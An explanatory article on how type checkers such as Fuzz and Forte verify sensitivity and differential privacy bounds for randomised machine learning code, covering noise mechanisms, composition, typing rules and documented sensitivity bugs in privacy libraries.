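# Type checking numerical safety guarantees for randomised machine learning algorithms

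## Randomised learning, numerical guarantees and type checking

A type checker is a program that examines another program's source code and accepts or rejects it before it runs. Most type checkers catch simple mistakes, such as dividing a name by two. Since 2010, researchers have also built type checkers for numerical claims, especially the privacy claim that one person's record can change the results of a computation by no more than a stated amount. Machine learning is a natural use for these checkers because a model can memorise parts of its training data and is often given to people who should never see that data.

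### Why a training run is random

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until a measure of its error, called the loss, is small. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that together give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The algorithm changes the weights slightly in the opposite direction, computes a new gradient and repeats, often many thousands of times. Stochastic gradient descent saves time by computing each gradient from a small random batch of records instead of the whole dataset.

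Chance enters through the batches, through the initial weights, which the program usually draws at random, and, in private training, through noise that the program adds on purpose. Two runs of the same code on the same data will normally produce different models. Reed and Pierce introduced types for this purpose in their 2010 paper, *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*. They ran a private version of k-means, which looks for the centres of clusters, three times on 12,500 synthetic points. The answers were usually reasonably close to the true centres but did not match them exactly.

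A randomised learning algorithm is best understood as a function from datasets to probability distributions over models. Sato (2026) defines a private "mechanism", the field's word for such an algorithm, this way in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*. A guarantee about the algorithm must describe the distribution, because any single model is only one draw from it.

The guarantee also has to cover every possible dataset, partly because the programmer does not know which data the program will run on. Another reason is that removing one record may leave the median of one dataset unchanged but move the median of another a long way. If a program chose its noise to suit the dataset, the amount of noise could therefore reveal information about the data.

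### Neighbouring datasets and differential privacy

Privacy guarantees compare neighbouring datasets, which differ in one protected unit. The unit may be a single training example or everything one user contributed, and the choice matters a great deal when one user supplies hundreds of examples. The two common conventions for neighbours are add-or-remove, where one dataset has a record that the other lacks, and substitution, where both have the same size and one record has different contents.

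A randomised algorithm M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.718. If some outcome has probability 1% without a person's record, its probability with the record is at most about 2.7%. The outcome can be any consequence of the output, including events outside the computer. Reed and Pierce give the example of a patient who fears losing their health insurance because of a hospital study. At ε = 0.1, a 5% chance of losing it can rise to at most about 5.5%.

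The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023), a survey of private machine learning, reports that analysts typically choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics, while deep learning practitioners accept values up to 10. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so an outcome with a 1% probability could become almost certain. The survey defends weak guarantees as better than none, which may well be right in practice, but a checker that verifies ε = 10 has verified a rather loose bound.

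Most private learning uses a relaxed definition with a second number, δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The δ allows for outcomes that break the ε bound. Ponomareva and colleagues use a worst case to explain why it needs to be very small. In this case, each of n records has a probability δ of triggering an output that could not occur without that record. An attacker who sees the output knows that the record was in the data, so the expected number of people exposed is δn. With a million records, that is one person at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 0.01 at δ = 10⁻⁸. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n.

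The neighbour convention changes what ε means. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so an ε guarantee under add-or-remove gives a 2ε guarantee under substitution. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (2025) notes that the conversion does not work in the other direction in general. For example, a program that publishes the exact number of records reveals nothing under substitution, because neighbours always have equal size, but it violates add-or-remove privacy at every finite ε. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) observes that work on privacy often glosses over this choice, which matters for precise bounds on algorithms that sample random batches.

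### Sensitivity and noise

How much noise does a computation need? That depends on its sensitivity, the most that its result can move per unit of distance between its inputs. A function f has sensitivity c if

distance(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c · distance(x, y)

for all inputs x and y. Doubling a number has sensitivity 2. Squaring has no finite sensitivity, because the gap between x² and y² can grow without limit while x and y stay one apart. When the inputs are datasets and neighbours lie at distance 1, sensitivity is simply the largest change that one record can cause.

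Counting the patients over 40 in a hospital database and counting those over 40 named John Doe both have sensitivity 1 under add-or-remove. Reed and Pierce point out that both queries therefore need the same noise. An error of 100 does little harm to a count in the thousands but makes a count of zero or one useless. The sensitivity of a histogram, where each record falls into one bin, depends on the convention. *Differentially Private High-Dimensional Approximate Range Counting, Revisited* (2024) states that the histogram's total change is 1 when a record is added or removed and 2 when a record moves between bins.

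Some computations have no usable bound on their sensitivity. One extreme entry can shift a sum by any amount, and the gradient of a neural network's loss may have infinite sensitivity or a finite sensitivity that nobody can calculate. The standard remedy is clipping, which forces each entry into a fixed range or scales each record's gradient down to length C if it is longer. DP-SGD, the main private training algorithm, clips gradients before adding noise.

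The Laplace mechanism, one of the two most widely used noise mechanisms, adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and exponentially falling tails. If the sensitivity is c, noise of scale c/ε makes the result ε-differentially private. For outputs with several coordinates, c is the ℓ₁ sensitivity, which sums the absolute changes across coordinates.

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a normal distribution. In its classical form, which holds for ε below 1, the standard deviation is

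σ = c₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where c₂ is the ℓ₂ sensitivity, the ordinary straight-line length of the change. Gaussian noise cannot give a guarantee with δ = 0. If one record shifts the centre of a normal curve, the ratio between the old and new curves grows without limit in the tails, so no finite ε covers every outcome.

The Gaussian mechanism can add much less noise than the Laplace mechanism when one record affects many numbers. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise added to a single count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 for Laplace and 10.6 for Gaussian, so Laplace is better. But if one record can move each of 10,000 numbers by 1, the ℓ₁ sensitivity is 10,000 while the ℓ₂ sensitivity is only 100. The standard deviation per number is then about 28,000 for Laplace noise and 1,060 for Gaussian noise. In most neural networks, gradients have at least 10,000 coordinates, which is why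 private training relies on the Gaussian mechanism.

### Composition and post-processing

A training run uses the data many times, and each use reduces privacy. The basic composition rule adds the privacy parameters: a computation with (ε₁, δ₁) followed by one with (ε₂, δ₂) on the same data satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). Sato states the rule in its adaptive form, where the second computation may depend on the output of the first. Training requires this form because each gradient depends on weights that earlier steps produced. Over a long run, simple addition overstates the true privacy loss, and more refined measures give smaller totals.

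The privacy guarantee is stronger when computations use separate parts of the data. If a program splits the records into disjoint groups and queries each group once, the overall ε for adding or removing one record is the largest ε of any single query, because that record affects only one group.

Post-processing, meaning any further computation on a private output that does not go back to the data, preserves the output's privacy guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues apply this to learning. If every gradient is private, the weight updates are post-processing, so the trained network has the combined guarantee of its gradients.

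The private k-means program uses all of these rules. Each iteration computes three noisy totals per cluster: the sum of the horizontal coordinates, the sum of the vertical coordinates and the number of points. Because the clusters are disjoint, one iteration is 3ε-differentially private however many clusters there are, and two iterations are 6ε-differentially private. Reed and Pierce set 6ε to 0.05, which gives noise of scale 120 on each count. Dividing the noisy sums by the noisy counts gives the new centres and loses no further privacy.

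### Types that carry a number

A type is a label that describes what kind of value an expression produces and how a program may use it. For example, a function that measures the length of a text has the type "text to whole number". A type checker derives the type of each expression from the types of its parts. If the program passes a date to the length function, the types do not match and the checker rejects the code, even if that line would rarely run.

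Soundness is the theorem that every program the checker accepts has the property its type specifies. For ordinary types, the property is the absence of a certain class of runtime errors. A sound checker may also reject programs that have the property, and useful checkers regularly do, because no algorithm can decide such properties exactly for all programs.

Reed and Pierce made sensitivity part of a function's type. In their language, which later work calls Fuzz, the type of a function on databases includes a bound on how far its result can move when the database changes. The soundness theorem, metric preservation, guarantees that nearby inputs lead to outputs within the bound given by the type.

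Consider a program that counts the records in a database, counts them again and adds the two results. Each count has sensitivity 1 and the checker derives 2 for the sum. If the program then adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, the noise fits a sensitivity of 1, and the whole program is 2ε-differentially private. A programmer who declares ε gets a type error. (The checker does assume that the noise function really draws from the Laplace distribution; such a built-in is a trusted primitive.)

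*Forte* (Abuah, 2026), a recent system for the Rust programming language, applies the same idea to a more realistic mistake. The example program clamps each value in a dataset of public, fixed size to a fixed interval, then sums the results. If the values are ages clamped to between 18 and 100, replacing one record can change an 18 to a 100, so the sum has sensitivity 82. A programmer might wrongly claim sensitivity 1 because clamping never increases the distance between two numbers. Forte's checker rejects that claim, and it also rejects the sum if the programmer forgets to clamp the values.

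Abuah stresses two ways in which sensitivity errors differ from ordinary type errors. A wrong sensitivity produces no symptom, since the program runs and its output looks plausible. Also, an ordinary soundness theorem concerns one run of a program, whereas a sensitivity claim relates two runs on two inputs. Only one of those runs takes place in normal use.

### The algorithm, the run and the model

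Differential privacy is a property of the learning algorithm, although people speak loosely of "a private model". If one laboratory trains with a differentially private algorithm and another with a non-private one, both could by chance arrive at identical weights. Only the first laboratory's model would come with a guarantee, and nobody could tell which model that was by inspecting the weights.

Inspecting one run of an algorithm, on one dataset with one set of random draws, can reveal a fault but cannot establish the guarantee, which covers all datasets and all draws. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records a run, replays it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random outcomes, and compares the sensitivity declared in the code with the measured distance. A measured distance above the declared sensitivity proves a bug, but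 one below it shows only that this pair of datasets did not expose one. An auditor can also run the algorithm many times on two neighbouring datasets and compare the resulting distributions, which tests the algorithm itself, though only by sampling.

The trained model is a fixed function, and one can check some of its properties without knowing how it was trained, such as whether an image classifier keeps its answer when each pixel changes slightly. Researchers also attack trained models to see whether they can extract training data. Ponomareva and colleagues caution against calling a model private just because it withstands such attacks, since resistance to particular attacks does not bound how much other attacks could reveal.

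Type checking, as used here, applies to the algorithm, so the checker needs neither the data nor a finished model. Its result holds for every later run of the same code, provided that the trusted primitives behave as stated.

### Why privacy is the main example

Differential privacy is unusually well suited to type checking. Reed and Pierce showed that if the distance between two probability distributions is defined as the logarithm of the largest ratio of their probabilities, divided by ε, then an ε-differentially private function is exactly a function of sensitivity 1 from data to distributions. The privacy guarantee is therefore another sensitivity bound, and the checker needs no separate theory for it. A checker also derives a program's type from the types of its parts, and privacy losses combine in the same way.

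There is also demand for such checks. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy. NIST also warns that a lack of standards makes vendors' claims hard to judge, and has responded with official guidance on assessing them, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Differential privacy guarantees less than the everyday word "privacy" suggests. As Ponomareva and colleagues point out, it concerns anonymity in what a computation releases, not whether people agreed to the use of their data or who could see the raw records during processing.

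## Errors in private learning code and the case for checking before the run

Privacy bugs are hard to notice because a program that adds too little noise gives more accurate results. In the earlier example of the clamped ages, a programmer who wants ε = 1 but claims sensitivity 1 instead of 82 adds Laplace noise of scale 1 where the sum needs scale 82. The published sum is then very close to the true sum, so testing the program for accuracy won't reveal the bug. Its real ε is 82, which gives practically no protection because e^82 is about 4 × 10³⁵.

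### Why ordinary tests miss these errors

Ordinary software tests run a program on a few inputs, while a sensitivity claim covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations, and they give examples of bugs that typical data would hide. In the SmartNoise SDK, a privacy toolkit, the covariance routine limited extreme values in a copy of the data but then used the original. Tests on data without extreme values would not reveal this bug.

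Another example comes from diffprivlib, IBM's privacy library. Its linear regression needed the square of a feature's largest possible absolute value, but the code used only the feature's lower bound. This gives the right answer for a feature between −1 and 1, but for a feature between 0 and 10 it gives a sensitivity of 0 instead of 100, so that term gets no noise. To find the error by testing, someone would have to think of trying the second kind of feature. A type checker can treat the bounds as unknowns, lo and hi, and check whether lo² is always at least as large as hi². It isn't, so the checker rejects the code without a test case.

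A correct bound can also become wrong when somebody edits the code. JAM, an algorithm for producing synthetic data, scores candidate statistics by subtracting one error from another. Replacing one record can move each error by 2, in opposite directions, so the score has sensitivity 4. The original research code used 4, but the version that Cebere and colleagues audited used a smaller number, apparently because developers made a mistake when moving the code into a new package. Re-running a type checker after each edit would guard against this and need not take long. Abuah reports that a laptop can check all 64 functions in the Forte library in 0.41 seconds.

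A laboratory that finds such an error after training has to discard the weights and pay for another run. If it has already released the model, retraining doesn't undo the privacy loss. Suppose the released model was meant to have ε = 1 but had ε = 2, and the laboratory then releases a corrected model with ε = 1, trained on the same data. By basic composition, the combined guarantee for the people in the data is only ε = 3.

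Tests can also run long before full training. Cebere and colleagues designed their tool to run on datasets of around 200 records whenever a developer changes the code. A stronger reason to prefer a type checker than its ability to run early is that it covers all datasets. Tests can also miss rare random events, because a failure with probability 0.01% may never occur during testing.

### Underestimated sensitivity in deployed libraries

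*Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that experts also get sensitivity wrong. It studies the bounded sum, which adds up values that each lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. This sum is a basic building block of private computation, and each step of DP-SGD relies on a sum of this kind. In theory, its sensitivity is the larger of |L| and |U| under add-or-remove, and U − L under substitution.

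The team found these formulas in Google's differential privacy library, diffprivlib, SmartNoise, Meta's training library Opacus, the SQL system Chorus that Uber deployed, and the older research system Airavat. The formulas are correct for exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so the computed sum can change by much more than the true sum.

One cause is overflow. An 8-bit integer holds values from 0 to 255, and in many programming languages a sum that passes 255 wraps around, starting again from 0. Adding a record worth 1 to a dataset that sums to 255 therefore changes the computed sum from 255 to 0. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a 64-bit example with 131,073 records, each between 0 and 2⁴⁷. Changing one record moves the computed sum by more than 65,000 times the sensitivity in the formula, so a program that claims ε = 1 has an ε above 65,000. The problem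 disappears if the noise wraps around in the same way as the sum. Several libraries already did this, perhaps by accident, but Diffprivlib did not.

Rounding causes similar trouble. Floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, have gaps between them that widen as the numbers grow, and the computer rounds any sum that falls in a gap. With 17 records in a very narrow range, replacing one record can change the final rounding from down to up, which moves the computed sum 16 times as far as the formula allows. That example relies on U − L being tiny, which matters only under substitution. Under add-or-remove, rounding errors have to build up over many records. The team's 64-bit example uses about a billion records to reach 33 times the stated sensitivity.

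Even the order in which records are added can change the sum. Suppose a dataset contains about 16.8 million ones and 8.4 million twos, stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Adding the ones first gives the correct total, 33.5 million. Adding the twos first gives 16.8 million, and at that size the gap between neighbouring numbers is 2. Each 1 added after that lands halfway across the gap and rounds back down, so the total stays at 16.8 million. The two totals come from the same records but differ by about 8.4 million times the sensitivity under add-or-remove.

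Casacuberta and colleagues tested their examples on working libraries. They ran diffprivlib's sum at ε = 0.5 on two neighbouring datasets, 10,000 times each. At that ε, no outcome should be more than about 1.65 times as likely on one dataset as on the other. A simple threshold on the output identified the dataset correctly every time in the overflow example, and in all but 3 of 20,000 runs in a rounding example with 33 records.

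These datasets are contrived. To attack real data, someone would need to control how the system transforms each record before summing the results, which some interactive query systems allow. The team hypothesises that someone who can supply a custom loss function could attack DP-SGD in the same way. A company that trains a model with its own code is probably in little immediate danger, but its privacy proof no longer describes the program it runs.

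A type checker would have missed most of these errors. The libraries used the correct formulas for exact arithmetic, and a checker that assumes exact arithmetic would derive the same formulas and accept the code. Abuah cites the 2022 findings as a reason to build Forte, but also states that overflow and rounding fall outside its guarantee. The findings are good evidence that sensitivity claims need formal scrutiny, though rather weak evidence that sensitivity types should provide it. Casacuberta and colleagues discovered the problem while writing mathematical proofs for OpenDP, an open-source privacy library that grew out of the same project as SmartNoise. One of their repairs is an early check. If the limits and the number of records are public, the program can confirm that the largest possible sum fits in its integer format before it touches the data.

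### How much of OpenDP has a written proof

In OpenDP, each data transformation, such as a clamp or a sum, comes with a stability map, a small function that takes the distance between two input datasets and returns the most that the outputs can differ. The library uses this result to set the noise, without checking that it is correct. If a developer writes the wrong constant in the map, the mistake affects every program that uses the transformation.

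Abuah surveyed the OpenDP code in September 2026 and counted 109 hand-written proof documents, nearly 39,000 words in all. Most of them cover topics other than stability maps, such as noise mechanisms and accuracy. The transformation code contains 68 trusted stability maps, and only 14 of these have a proof document next to the code or linked from it. The other 54 are justified by a comment in the code or a reference to a paper, and they include every version of the bounded sum, the operation that caused the trouble in 2022.

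A constant can be correct even if it has no proof document. Abuah rebuilt several OpenDP computations in Forte, including some without proof documents, and the constants matched OpenDP's once both used the same units. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenDP is wrong, but it shows that most of these constants depend on a review that left no full written argument, so the next developer will find it hard to tell whether an edit is safe.

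### Which errors a checker can reject

The table lists common kinds of error. Most of the named examples come from Cebere and colleagues, and the right-hand column assumes a checker like Forte, which tracks noise and privacy budgets as well as sensitivity. (A privacy budget is the total ε that a program may use.)

| Error | Example | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighbour convention | Treating the number of records as public under add-or-remove | Rejects it if the data's type includes the convention, but cannot tell whether the programmer declared the right one |
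| Missing clamp | SmartNoise's covariance routine used the original data | Rejects it, because the checker has no rule for summing unbounded values |
| Wrong constant | JAM used a sensitivity below 4 | Rejects it if the checker derives the constant from the code, but accepts it inside a trusted primitive |
| Under-scaled noise | In Synthcity, a synthetic data library, the noise fell to zero when two settings were equal | Rejects it if the noise function's type ties the noise to the sensitivity and ε |
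| Overspent budget | A data engine from the company MOSTLY AI ran two private steps and counted one | Rejects a budget spent twice, but Forte cannot stop a program from creating a second budget |
| Branching on private data | The same engine used raw data to decide whether to run a private step | Rejects it, because Forte allows branches only on public values |
| Faulty sampler | A "Laplace" function draws from some other distribution | Cannot see it |
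| Wrong accounting assumption | A program counts only the largest ε for queries on separate groups, but the groups overlap | Cannot see it if the program merely asserts that the groups are separate |
| Overflow or rounding | The bounded sums described above | Cannot see it if the checker assumes exact arithmetic |

The "rejects" entries are predictions based on Forte's rules. The audited libraries run in Python and Forte checks Rust, so their developers would have had to write the code differently for Forte to check it. Abuah confirmed that Forte rejects programs that use wrong constants, add too little noise or exceed their privacy budget, but wrote those faulty programs specifically to test it.

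It is unclear how many real bugs fall in the rows that a checker can handle. Cebere and colleagues argue that most privacy violations come from the code around the noise functions, including wrong sensitivities, badly scaled noise and faulty accounting. If they are right, that favours type checking. However, they designed their tool to look for these errors and stopped auditing each implementation at the first bug. Their results show that such bugs are common enough to matter, but not how common they are compared with faulty samplers.

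A checker would also accept some bugs that do not harm privacy. SmartNoise's SQL tool left a logarithm out of a formula for total privacy loss, which made the reported loss larger than necessary, so users got less accuracy than they could have had for the same guarantee. A sound checker would accept this overestimate because it verifies only that the stated loss is large enough.

### Vetted libraries and expert review

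Many practitioners would say the solution to these errors is to use a good library. Cebere and colleagues agree, and recommend systems such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics that build programs from reviewed parts. Their audit found no violations in the components they tested from OpenDP, Google's library and the training library JAX Privacy. OpenDP also does part of a type checker's job by automatically combining the stability maps when a program chains two transformations.

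For standard statistics, this advice seems right, and a separate type checker would probably add little. But expert review has a mixed record. Before 2022, the privacy researcher Ilya Mironov had suggested that floating-point sums could break sensitivity bounds. According to Casacuberta and colleagues, the suggestion went mostly unnoticed, and the same weakness remained in essentially every library. Mironov's proposed remedy, a more careful method of summation, does not stop their rounding attack.

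A review also covers only a particular version of the code. JAM shows how a correct constant can become wrong when code moves from one package to another. Machine learning researchers often change the training algorithm itself, and a new algorithm may have no reviewed version. They can take the noise function from a trusted library and still give it the wrong sensitivity. The case for type checking is strongest in new code that connects trusted parts.

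### The limited use of formal languages

Sensitivity type systems have existed since 2010, but Cebere and colleagues write that formal languages for privacy have seen "little practical adoption". They blame the effort of learning specialised languages and the difficulty of fitting them into existing data systems. A company with a large Python codebase is unlikely to rewrite it to obtain a proof.

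Forte partly answers this objection because it is an ordinary library for an existing language. Abuah's example programs contain 131 lines of code, of which 23 state types for the checker, and only one needed extra hints. These demands are modest, but the examples are small, and 31 of OpenDP's 68 stability maps belong to code built on Polars, a data-processing library that Forte cannot yet handle. Forte also cannot express the ℓ₂ sensitivities that the Gaussian mechanism needs, which rules out the usual form of private training for now.

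The objection accurately describes current practice, but it is less convincing as a reason to give up on type checking, because a team need not check its whole system. Cebere and colleagues recommend that developers keep the code that aggregates private data and adds noise in a separate block, away from data loading and post-processing. They suggest this mainly to make testing easier, but it would also give a type checker a much smaller program to examine. The rest of the system could stay in its original language, as long as it passes the block the right kind of data and never uses the raw records to make decisions.

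## How a type checker bounds sensitivity and privacy loss

The code that aggregates private data and adds noise is often short enough for a checker to work through one expression at a time. The standard example is Fuzz, a language introduced by Reed and Pierce in 2010. *Solo* (Abuah, Darais and Near, 2021) lists five later systems among its descendants. Fuzz is a functional language in which a variable never changes once it has a value, though some later systems also handle code that overwrites variables. The checker gives each variable a number, combines these numbers by addition and multiplication, and compares the result with the programmer's declared bound.

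### A distance for every type

Sensitivity compares how far an output moves with how far an input moves, so Fuzz defines a distance for every type. The distance between two real numbers is |x − y|. The distance between two sets is the number of elements that are in only one of them, so adding or removing one row of a database moves the database by 1.

The distance between two lists of equal length is the sum of the differences between their corresponding entries. Lists of different lengths are infinitely far apart, so Fuzz does not protect the length of a list. The values true and false are also infinitely far apart, which makes it hard for a program to branch on private data, as explained below.

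Fuzz can also rescale distances. The type ![s] τ contains the same values as τ, but the distances between them are s times as large. Two numbers that are 1 apart in ℝ, the type of real numbers, are 3 apart in ![3] ℝ. Fuzz therefore needs only one kind of arrow for functions with bounded sensitivity, τ ⊸ τ′, which is the type of functions from τ to τ′ with sensitivity 1. A function that triples its input has sensitivity 3 when its input comes from ℝ, but sensitivity 1 when its input comes from ![3] ℝ, so its type is ![3] ℝ ⊸ ℝ. Functions with no bound have the ordinary arrow, τ → τ′, which is equivalent to setting s to infinity.

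### The typing rules

A typing claim in Fuzz looks like this:

x :[2] ℝ, y :[1] ℝ ⊢ x + x + y : ℝ

The part after the symbol ⊢ means that x + x + y is a real number. The part before it, called the context, means that the result moves by at most 2 for each unit x moves, plus 1 for each unit y moves. Γ stands for any context. The sum Γ₁ + Γ₂ adds the numbers of two contexts variable by variable, and s·Γ multiplies every number in Γ by s. The notation λx. e means a function that takes x and returns e.

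| Expression | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | x :[r] τ ⊢ x : τ, if r ≥ 1 | A variable moves exactly as far as itself, and any larger bound is also true. |
| Function | If Γ, x :[1] τ ⊢ e : τ′, then Γ ⊢ λx. e : τ ⊸ τ′ | If the body moves no further than x, the function has sensitivity 1. |
| Application | If Γ₁ ⊢ f : τ ⊸ τ′ and Γ₂ ⊢ e : τ, then Γ₁ + Γ₂ ⊢ f e : τ′ | The result depends on whatever the function and its argument depend on, so their numbers add. |
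| Scaling | If Γ ⊢ e : τ, then s·Γ ⊢ !e : ![s] τ | Enlarging the distances of the result by s multiplies every number by s. |
| Sum pair | If Γ₁ ⊢ e₁ : τ₁ and Γ₂ ⊢ e₂ : τ₂, then Γ₁ + Γ₂ ⊢ (e₁, e₂) : τ₁ ⊗ τ₂ | The distance between two pairs is the sum over both components, so the numbers add. |
| Max pair | If Γ ⊢ e₁ : τ₁ and Γ ⊢ e₂ : τ₂, then Γ ⊢ ⟨e₁, e₂⟩ : τ₁ & τ₂ | The distance between two pairs is that of the component that moves further, so one context covers both. |

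These rules are enough to find the sensitivity of 3x + x:

1. The variable rule gives x :[1] ℝ ⊢ x : ℝ.
2. Scaling by 3 gives x :[3] ℝ ⊢ !x : ![3] ℝ. The tripling function accepts this type and depends on no variables itself, so x :[3] ℝ ⊢ 3x : ℝ.
3. The sum pair (3x, x) adds the numbers from the first two steps, which gives x :[4] ℝ ⊢ (3x, x) : ℝ ⊗ ℝ.
4. Addition has type ℝ ⊗ ℝ ⊸ ℝ, because a sum moves no further than its two parts combined. Applying it gives x :[4] ℝ ⊢ 3x + x : ℝ.

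The checker reaches 4 by counting uses of x. It does not simplify 3x + x to 4x, so its bounds are sometimes too large. Subtraction also has type ℝ ⊗ ℝ ⊸ ℝ, so the checker derives 4 for 3x − x, whose true sensitivity is 2. It derives 2 for x − x, which is always zero. These bounds are safe, but a program that relies on them adds more noise than necessary.

Sensitivities multiply when one function's output becomes another's input. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* (Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a function that returns 3z + 8 and receives 5x as its argument. The argument has sensitivity 5 in x, and the function has type ![3] ℝ ⊸ ℝ, where 3 is its sensitivity. Scaling multiplies 5 by 3, so the result has sensitivity 15 in x. The 8 adds nothing to the sensitivity because it is the same for every input.

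If x moves by 1, the sum pair (x, x) moves by 2 and the max pair ⟨x, x⟩ moves by 1. A program can use both components of a sum pair together, for instance by adding them. It can take either component of a max pair, but the type ℝ & ℝ ⊸ ℝ would be wrong for addition, because when the pair moves by 1, both components can move by 1 and shift the total by 2.

Reed and Pierce took the idea of counting uses from linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof consumes. They showed that an algorithm can always decide whether a Fuzz program satisfies the rules. The algorithm starts with the variables, where each use counts as 1, and works outwards to find the smallest numbers that the rules allow.

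### Clamping and summing ages

Consider a hospital that wants the total age of its patients, with each age clamped to between 0 and 100. Fuzz has a built-in sum that takes a function and a set of rows. It applies the function to each row, clips the result to between −1 and 1, and adds up the results. Because of the clipping, adding or removing one row changes the sum by at most 1. Its type is

sum : (row → ℝ) → row set ⊸ ℝ

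To work with this range, the program divides each clamped age by 100 and multiplies the final sum by 100:

total(rows) = 100 · sum(λr. clamp(age(r)) / 100)(rows)

The derivation takes four steps:

1. The inner function turns a row into a number between 0 and 1. Its type is row → ℝ, with the ordinary arrow, so it can do whatever it likes with a single row. It never mentions the variable rows and therefore adds nothing to that variable's number.
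2. The variable rule gives rows the number 1.
3. Applying the sum, which has sensitivity 1 in its set of rows, keeps the number at 1.
4. Multiplying by 100 scales it to 100.

The query therefore has type ![100] row set ⊸ ℝ. Under add-or-remove, neighbouring databases are at distance 1, so the total changes by at most 100. This bound is correct because the hospital could add a patient aged 100.

The same type gives a loose bound under substitution. Replacing one row removes an element from the set and adds another, so the two databases are at distance 2, and the type bounds the change in the total by 200. The total can actually change by at most 100, when a newborn replaces a patient aged 100. A program that scaled its noise to the bound of 200 would add twice as much as necessary.

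The programmer can fix this by centring the ages. If the program subtracts 50 from each clamped age, every row contributes between −50 and 50, and the same derivation gives rows the number 50. A substitution is still two steps, so the bound is 100. The program then adds back 50 times the number of patients, which is public under substitution and so adds no privacy loss. Subtracting the midpoint works for any interval from L to U and gives a bound of U − L, the textbook sensitivity of a bounded sum under substitution.

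Forte, the recent Rust system, gets the same result without centring. It has a type for datasets of public, fixed size that measures distance as the number of replaced rows. Its rule for sums multiplies that number by the width of the interval, here 100. OpenDP, the open-source privacy library, counts a replacement as distance 2, then halves the distance, rounds down and multiplies by the width. Abuah notes that the two conventions agree.

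Units matter because a programmer can misread a correct type. Suppose a program stores the ages as a list of fixed length and adds them up. Fuzz correctly gives this function sensitivity 1, because changing an age by one year changes the total by one year. But the distance is in years, and replacing one patient can change the list by many years. A programmer who thinks the 1 means "per patient" would add far too little noise. The distance in the type has to match the privacy guarantee's definition of neighbours, which is why Forte has separate vector types for the two kinds of distance.

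What happens if the programmer forgets to clamp? In Fuzz, the built-in sum clips every row anyway, so the program is still safe. A patient whose age someone entered as 400 would add 100 to the total. Now suppose a language has a plain sum that doesn't clip. One row can change this sum by any amount, so the only correct type for it uses the ordinary arrow. Applying a function of this kind multiplies the context of its argument by infinity:

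If Γ₁ ⊢ f : τ → τ′ and Γ₂ ⊢ e : τ, then Γ₁ + ∞·Γ₂ ⊢ f e : τ′

The variable `rows` then has sensitivity ∞. If the programmer declared a sensitivity of 100, the checker has to show that ∞ ≤ 100, which is false, so it rejects the program. If the programmer declared no sensitivity, the checker would accept the plain sum as an ordinary function, but no amount of noise added to the sum later would give a finite ε.

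### Branching on private data

A program branches when it tests a condition and runs different code depending on the answer. Suppose a hospital's program outputs 0 if the total age of its patients exceeds 250,000, and a million otherwise. Adding a patient aged 50 to a database with a total of 249,990 raises the total by only 50, to 250,040, but changes the output by a million.

No finite sensitivity covers such a jump, however small the change in the total. Fuzz therefore gives "greater than" an ordinary arrow, and the variable rows gets sensitivity ∞ as soon as the program compares the total with a threshold. This happens even if both branches return the same value, because the typing rule doesn't compare their outputs. When the condition depends only on public values, the checker allows branching and uses one bound large enough for both branches. Solo, by Abuah and colleagues, bans branching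 on sensitive values altogether.

A program may filter a database by testing each row separately, for example to keep only the patients over 40. The test can have type row → bool with the ordinary arrow. Adding one patient to the database adds at most one patient to the filtered set, so the filter has sensitivity 1 whatever the test does.

If the test runs forever on one patient's row, the program finishes only when that patient is absent. Reed and Pierce suggest setting a time limit for each row and having the filter leave out any row that exceeds it. They also consider a weaker theorem that covers only pairs of runs that both finish, but they regard it as much less suitable for privacy.

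Grouping rows by a key, such as patients by ward, has sensitivity 2 because a new patient changes one group, which Fuzz counts as removing the old group and inserting the new one. Joining two tables on a key that is unique in each has sensitivity 1. A Cartesian product, which pairs every row of one table with every row of another, has no finite sensitivity because one new row creates as many pairs as the other table has rows.

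Sorting a list of numbers has sensitivity 1, even though most sorting algorithms compare private values. The order can change abruptly when one number overtakes another, but the two numbers are equal at that moment, so swapping them makes no difference. The checker can't derive this from the comparisons, so Reed and Pierce add a trusted primitive that takes two numbers and returns them in order. Programmers can use it to write insertion sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, and the somewhat faster bitonic sort. Whether merge sort or quicksort can be written in Fuzz was an open question in 2010.

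### Metric preservation

The soundness theorem, metric preservation, connects these rules to what happens when a program runs. Suppose the checker has accepted

x₁ :[r₁] τ₁, …, xₙ :[rₙ] τₙ ⊢ e : τ

and someone runs e twice. Between the two runs, the value of each xᵢ differs by a distance sᵢ. If one run finishes with the value v, the other finishes with some value v′, and

distance(v, v′) ≤ r₁s₁ + … + rₙsₙ.

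For example, if a program has sensitivity 4 in x and 1 in y, and two runs differ by 2 in x and 3 in y, their results differ by at most 4·2 + 1·3 = 11. Fuzz defines ∞·0 as 0, so a variable with sensitivity ∞ adds nothing to this bound if its value is the same in both runs. A program can therefore use public inputs, such as the number of clusters in k-means, without restriction.

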